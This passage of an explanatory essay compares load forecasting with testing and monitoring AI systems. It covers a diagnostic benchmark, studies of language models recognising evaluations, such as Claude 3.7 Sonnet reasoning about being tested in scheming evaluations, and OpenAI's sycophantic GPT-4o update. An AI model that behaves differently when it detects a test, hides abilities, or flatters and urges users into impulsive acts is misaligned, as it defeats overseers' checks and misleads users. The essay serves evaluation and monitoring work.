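The system's lead over the physicians was 14 points smaller on typical cases than on very hard ones, and 11 of those points came from the physicians scoring higher. Someone who saw only the system's scores would conclude that the type of case hardly matters. In an emergency department where 5% of patients are very hard cases, the weighted lead is 0.05 × 47 + 0.95 × 33 ≈ 34 points, so the headline figure of 47 is a poor guide to the system's likely benefit there.

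The system did slightly worse on the cases that physicians found easier. One possible reason is that the journal's cases are richly detailed and have a definite answer, while emergency records are messier. The journal's cases are also public, so the underlying models may have trained on some of them.

The physicians' score also depends on the test conditions. On the 304 journal cases, physicians without textbooks or internet search were right only 22% of the time, and comparing the AI with them would widen its lead to 61 points. All the physicians were generalists, although hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams. If specialists scored 70%, a figure invented here for illustration, the lead would shrink to 13 points.

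To measure what the panel of agents contributes, a hospital would have to compare it with the same model working alone. According to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the study's own data indicate that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. The study was also a simulation and, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, did not establish how patients would fare.

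### Models that recognise a test

Testing a load forecast doesn't change how much power a household draws, but a language model may behave differently if something in its input reveals that it is being tested. It might hide a dangerous ability, or act recklessly because it infers that a simulated action has no consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The transcript's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers used a fifth of the data to choose questions separately for each model, because questions that work well for one model can be close to useless for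 another.

The reported AUROC is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

The models may partly be recognising another model's style. In a separate experiment, six models each judged coding sessions that all six had produced. Every session came from real use, but the average share of "test" answers was 0.41 for sessions by Claude models, 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. Differences in which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation, where an unbiased measurement would give zero. Writing style had more effect than differences in users' requests. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the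 same family as the model being tested, and offer a statistical correction for when none exist. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 is uncorrected, so small differences between models may reflect the mix of transcripts.

These figures measure how well models recognise an evaluation when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. They cite other work on whether the model then acts differently. In one study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs that tested for scheming. In others, researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by strengthening or weakening the internal signals linked to test awareness. These later studies are better evidence that awareness affects behaviour, because they involved an intervention.

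Suppose a model responds harmfully to 2% of a certain kind of real request, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and gives no harmful responses in those. The measured rate would be 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%. A test ten times as large would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Apart from random variation, a model's response depends only on its input, so it can behave differently in tests than in use only if some sign in the input distinguishes the two. If the tester overlooks that sign, the change looks like concept drift, because the same request seems to lead to different behaviour in use. Once the tester counts the sign as part of the input, they can describe the change as covariate shift. Weighting the test cases still can't help if every test input carries the sign and no real request does, just as it couldn't when no test home had a heat pump.

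Passing a test is also weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise tests. Kaur recommends first trying the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a campaign of attempts draws a harmful response from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a new model passes, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. But if dangerous models would recognise two campaigns in three and behave well in them, only 30% would give a harmful response, and a pass would lower the odds by a factor of only 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.3. Trying the test on the reference model won't reveal this weakness unless that model recognises tests as readily as the new one.

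### Realistic tests and recorded conversations

Realistic tasks alone don't seem to be enough to keep models from recognising a test. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts of coding problems from SWE-bench and professional tasks from GDPval. At most 5% of its answers pointed to a test when they asked about the motivation behind the interactions, but more than 89% did when they asked about the origin of the same transcripts. The tasks looked like useful work, but the model still usually identified them as coming from a benchmark. Both benchmarks are public, so it may have known some of the tasks from training.

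Testers can instead start from recorded conversations. In a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, the tester deletes the last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write its own. The user's messages are genuine, but the earlier replies still come from another model.

Li and colleagues tried replacing more of the conversation, up to the last nine messages, but this did not remove the bias. However many messages they replaced, the model behind the original conversation still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in scores, with no downward trend. This is only indirect evidence about whether models recognise such tests. A direct experiment would ask a model to tell these edited conversations from its own unedited ones.

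In principle, the reply holds when a model gives a single answer to an exact copy of a real request, since nothing in the input distinguishes the copy from the original. It is harder to apply to agents, because an agent that deletes files or sends payments needs a simulated system to act on during a test, and it may detect that the system isn't real.

Recorded conversations, like historical load data, cover only what has already happened. If one conversation in 100,000 leads to a certain harm, a random sample of 10,000 will contain no example of it about 90% of the time. To test for a harm that rare, someone has to write requests that could lead to it, and a model may recognise those as a test.

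## Updating and monitoring AI systems after release

No set of tests covers every request that people will make, so developers also monitor an AI system in use and change it when something goes wrong. Load forecasters monitor and update their models under unusually good conditions: meter readings are prompt and frequent, everyone agrees that forecasts should match the readings closely, and reserve power covers forecast errors until the model is fixed. The table compares these conditions with those of three kinds of AI system.

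| Condition | Clinical risk model | Chat assistant | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt outcomes | Hours to months, and treatment can change the outcome | Ratings arrive at once, but users may never report harm from bad advice | Automatic tests take minutes, but a security flaw can stay hidden for months |
| One agreed measure | Partly: doctors can disagree about the diagnosis | No: a pleasing answer can be wrong | Partly: code can pass its tests and still be unsafe |
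| Frequent feedback | One outcome per patient | Many ratings, from users who choose to give them | Many results, but few serious failures |
| Tolerable interim errors | Often not: a missed patient may die | Depends on the advice | Not if the agent deletes data or sends money |

Software agents come closest to load forecasting in speed, but they can't be judged by their final output alone. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action, so a monitor also has to record the agent's steps.

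### Drift in clinical risk models

The case for regular retraining in clinical settings is fairly strong. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulates several years of using a model that predicts at triage whether a child will need hospital admission. The simulation uses real records and includes major disruptive events.

| Measure | Retrained weekly | Never retrained |
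|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.034 | 0.321 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The intercept measures overall bias and should be zero. Under its usual definition, an intercept of 0.321 means that the actual odds of admission are e<sup>0.321</sup> ≈ 1.38 times the predicted odds. If the model gives 100 children a 20% risk each, a hospital relying on it would prepare 20 beds but need about 26. If a model retrained weekly made the same prediction, the hospital would need about 21.

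A hospital that tracked only AUROC could miss this, because AUROC depends on how the model ranks patients, and raising everyone's odds by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. *Validation is not enough*, which followed several clinical systems after deployment, found that calibration drifted substantially while AUROC stayed acceptable for long periods. The drift was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or late data, than with changes in the patient population. These associations don't establish cause, but they suggest that a hospital should check its data feeds before retraining any model.

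Models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are harder to monitor and update because it can be unclear whether a patient had the condition. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* reports that deployed systems such as Epic's may perform worse than they did during development. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a newer commercial model at hospitals in three regions of the United States. The researchers compared sites at a sensitivity of 60%, at which the model misses four in ten patients with sepsis. They identified sepsis by a set of clinical criteria that doesn't always agree with a doctor's review of the record, and a model retrained on such labels would also learn their mistakes. The data came from just after the model's introduction at each site, so the study can't show whether its accuracy lasted.

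### Planned changes under US rules

A manufacturer that retrains a medical model changes a product that the regulator has already reviewed. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its current guidance, recommends that the plan describe three things:

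- the modifications the manufacturer intends to make;
- how it will develop, validate and introduce them;
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. A plan for the paediatric model might allow monthly retraining on the same inputs and require the calibration error to stay below a stated limit. Such a plan wouldn't cover adding a new input.

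*AEGIS* shows how a manufacturer might automate such a plan. Its example is a sepsis model, which it evaluates after each update on the same 4,067 patients. The system rejects an update if sensitivity is below 0.65 and sends it for clinical review if sensitivity is at least 0.65 but below 0.66. The gap between these thresholds is too small. The standard error of the estimated sensitivity would be about 0.0075 even if every patient had sepsis, and it is larger because only some did. A fixed test set protects against a bad update, but like an old load baseline, it becomes less representative over time as the hospital's patients change. *AEGIS* therefore also compares data distributions and raises an alarm when the drift is large.

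Okunola notes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that American and European regulators stress monitoring but don't specify how to detect a loss of performance. This leaves the harder problem of detection to manufacturers and hospitals, and any plan they follow will only cover failures that someone thought to include.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

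OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of an update that made its model more sycophantic. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company calls this an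 early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

To see how the weights matter, suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Above 60%, training favours flattery, although neither the answers nor the users have changed.

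OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and in a trial, a small group of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to score well on them. A load forecaster would make the same mistake by choosing a model for its low MAPE and then citing that MAPE as proof that the model suits a grid with a lot of solar.

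By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early, and block a release over behaviour problems even when the user trial looks good. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

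The GPT-4o update was a sudden concept drift for anyone relying on earlier tests of the model. The same request led to a different answer, and monitoring users' messages could not have revealed the change. Updates to load forecasting models can also go wrong, but a bad forecast produces a large error when compared with metered demand, whereas users may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

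A model can also alter its own future training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let *D*(θ) be the distribution of data that arises when people use a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the model's loss on an example *z*. Retraining on the latest data gives

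$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its deployment returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss on the resulting data.

The stable and optimal models can differ. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, a coin lands heads with a probability that rises with the prediction. For one choice of parameters, the stable model predicts 75% and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, which raises the true probability only to 77%. This prediction is further from the true probability, but its expected squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable. Similarly, a developer who rewards an assistant for predicting its users correctly might also reward it for making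 them more predictable.

Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose 40% of a group of patients develop sepsis without early treatment and 20% with it, and doctors treat early when the predicted risk is at least 30%. A model trained on untreated patients predicts 40%, so doctors treat the group early and 20% develop sepsis. Retrained on those results, the model predicts 20%, so doctors stop treating early, even though it worked, and the rate returns to 40%. Retraining will switch between the two predictions forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

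Recording early treatment as an input would help the model predict a patient's risk without treatment, just as recording occupancy helped with the household whose occupant began to work from home. But if doctors treat everyone in the group, the new data contains no untreated patients, so the model can't learn that risk from it.

### Heat pumps and batteries that respond to prices

Load forecasts become performative when they affect prices and customers respond. *Bidding Aggregated Flexibility in European Electricity Auctions* (2025) notes that heat pumps can move consumption from expensive to cheap hours with little effect on indoor temperature. Suppose a high load forecast for an hour raises its price, and customers then use less in that hour. In the linear model of Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, the load is

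$$y_t = s + \beta\,\hat{y}_t$$

where *s* is the part that doesn't depend on the forecast and β is the strength of the feedback. If the forecaster retrains on the latest day alone, the next forecast equals the latest load. The stable forecast is *s*/(1 − β), and each round multiplies the distance from it by β. Retraining therefore settles if β is between −1 and 1.

Two hypothetical towns each have a stable forecast of 100 MW. In one, *s* is 150 MW and β is −0.5, so customers remove 5 MW for every 10 MW added to the forecast. In the other, *s* is 220 MW and β is −1.2.

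| Day | Forecast, β = −0.5 | Load | Forecast, β = −1.2 | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 MW | 95 MW | 110 MW | 88 MW |
| 2 | 95 MW | 102.5 MW | 88 MW | 114.4 MW |
| 3 | 102.5 MW | 98.8 MW | 114.4 MW | 82.7 MW |
| 4 | 98.8 MW | 100.6 MW | 82.7 MW | 120.7 MW |

The first town's forecasts converge, while the second's get worse every day, until customers have nothing left to move.

Slower updating would stabilize the forecasts for the second town. If the forecaster moves only halfway from the old forecast to the latest load, the forecasts are 110, 99 and 100.1 MW. Each update by a filter with gain *K* multiplies the forecast's distance from 100 MW by 1 − *K*(1 − β), so *K* must be below about 0.91 here for the forecasts to settle. Fast updating helped after the lockdowns, but it can cause instability when customers respond to the forecast.

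The forecaster can also solve for the stable point. The second town's forecast changed by −22 MW and then by +26.4 MW, so β = 26.4 / (−22) = −1.2. Then *s* = 88 + 1.2 × 110 = 220 MW, and the stable forecast is 100 MW. Hardt proves that this works after any two updates if *s* and β stay constant. A change in the weather between the two days would make the estimate wrong.

*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) derives a similar condition for a whole market in which the operator uses a persistence forecast to set the price. Suppose 1% more load raises the price by 2%. If customers cut their use by 0.3% for each 1% rise in price, the load falls by 0.6% and the market settles. If they instead cut it by 0.6% for each 1%, the load falls by 1.2% and the swings grow. Roozbehani and colleagues expect batteries and automatic controls to increase volatility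 because they make customers more responsive to price.

Their assumption that the operator never learns how customers respond is pessimistic. Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, assumes instead that electricity retailers anticipate the response. If they expect batteries to charge in a cheap hour, they buy more energy for that hour, which raises its price and spreads the charging over other hours. Hirth simulated German homes, half of them with batteries. The homes' combined peak draw rose by 83% when prices did not adjust to battery charging and fell by 6% when they did. None of the 18 earlier simulations Hirth reviewed let prices adjust, so a forecaster who used them as test data would probably prepare for the wrong peaks.

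The 6% reduction depends on the market reaching its stable point, which Hirth's simulation computes directly. With identical batteries, a tiny price difference could lead all of them to charge in the same hour. Retailers would then anticipate this, the price for that hour would rise, and charging would shift again. *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new* (2026) explains that tariffs with prices fixed in advance can also restore the peak, because those prices can't rise when everyone charges at once.

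Forecasters can model how consumers respond to prices instead of relying on retraining to capture it later. *Short-term Forecasting of Price-responsive Loads Using Inverse Optimization* (2016) estimates a decision rule that would explain how buildings with heat pumps react to prices. In simulations, this method beat standard forecasting methods.

### AI systems whose users adapt

In the battery example, a high forecast reduces the load, but with recommendations and chat assistants, the feedback is often positive. People watch the videos that a site ranks highly, and those views make the videos look popular in the site's data. Hardt argues that retraining can still recover what people would have wanted regardless of the ranking. If clicks depend 10% on quality and 90% on ranking, β is 0.9, and retraining eventually ranks items by quality, though it takes 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of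 the initial error.

If β is above 1, smaller updates don't help. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can still make retraining settle, but on predictions of the wrong size. Their ranking is still right, which is enough for a site choosing what to show first but not for a doctor estimating a patient's risk.

This is the strongest theoretical argument for extending retraining to AI systems. Its weakness is that retraining fits the model to whatever part of the signal doesn't depend on the model, and that part may not be quality. If people like flattery whichever assistant they use, that preference is part of the stable signal, and retraining on their ratings reliably converges to a flattering assistant.

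Users also adapt by changing what they ask. In Hardt's model, this does no harm as long as every kind of request still occurs. But if an assistant handles legal questions badly and people stop asking them, its developer gets no new examples to use in improving it.

Language models also affect their training data when people publish text the models wrote. If each new model trains on 10% fresh human text and 90% text from its predecessor, Hardt calculates that the distance from human text shrinks by a tenth per round, so it halves in seven rounds. If the developer instead adds the same mixture to a growing pool of training data, halving the distance takes more than a thousand rounds, because old errors stay in the pool. Both results assume unlimited data. With finite samples, rare expressions can disappear from the generated text, and Hardt cites studies in which models degraded this way.

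A stable model may be too hard to compute, and may not exist at all when predictions strongly influence people's behaviour. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that learning methods still achieve a form of stability, however people respond, if their total loss stays close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Stability only means that the model fits the data its own use produces, so the developer still has to decide whether the model does what people need.

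### Monitoring with few or no labels

Calculating a deployed model's error rate requires the correct answers, or labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) lists substitutes that developers use when they have no labels, such as the model's own uncertainty or a second model's judgement.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a few true labels to correct a second model's judgements, much as expert scores corrected another model's ratings in the technical-support example. It raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of the average error since release exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance.

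Researchers tested this on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, they supplied one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, they added questions the model couldn't answer.

| Event | Language model | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True average error exceeds the limit | Step 280 | Step 600 |
| Alarm with labels and a second model | About step 500 | About step 760 |
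| Alarm with labels only | About step 530 | About step 800 |
| Alarm without labels | – | None during the test |

The second model shortened the 250-step delay on the language task by only about 30 steps. The alarm came sooner with a better second model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with the smallest model tested. Much of the delay comes from waiting for enough evidence. The researchers allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25% in most tests, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

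Averaging error over the whole period since release also makes the monitor slower to detect a change the longer it runs, as with the DDM drift detector. If the same jump in error had come after 2,000 good steps instead of 200, the average would have taken about 800 steps to exceed the limit instead of 80.

Monitoring without labels requires assumptions about how the model's confidence relates to its accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues note that these assumptions are hard to validate. In the image test, no alarm was raised, which shows that such monitoring can fail, though a single test doesn't show how common such failures are.

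A developer can monitor changes in the requests that users send to an AI system. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system used by a service with hundreds of millions of users. To protect privacy, the system works from structured descriptions of requests instead of their text. When the mix of requests changes, it can generate artificial requests that match the new mix, which the developer can use to update its tests. A language model couldn't reliably tell the artificial requests from human ones.

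This addresses covariate shift, but it would not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o, because the change was in the model's answers. Some of the descriptions include information about user satisfaction, but satisfaction was the misleading signal in April 2025.

Few studies show how well these methods work in practice. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and 9 report tests in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from outside academic research, including vendors' own claims.

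### Responding to an alarm

AI developers have an advantage over load forecasters when an update causes the problem, because they can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did within days. Restoring an old model doesn't help a load forecaster after a real change in demand, because customers no longer behave as they did when it was trained. Developers can also test an update on a small share of users first, and can change a model's instructions within hours, much as an operator corrects a forecast by hand.

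Testing an update on a small share of users limits the harm it can do, but it also yields less evidence of rare harms. Suppose an update causes a serious harm in one conversation in 100,000, and people hold 100 million conversations a day. A full release would cause about 1,000 cases a day, and a trial with 1% of users about ten. Ten cases are enough to stop the release if someone recognises them, but the developer will count them as successes if the users gave those answers a thumbs-up.

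Restoring an old version of an agent doesn't undo what the new version has done. If the new version has deleted a customer's only copy of a database, retraining it won't recover the data. The developer has to prevent irreversible errors from happening even once, for example by requiring a person's approval before such actions or by giving the agent access only to a copy.
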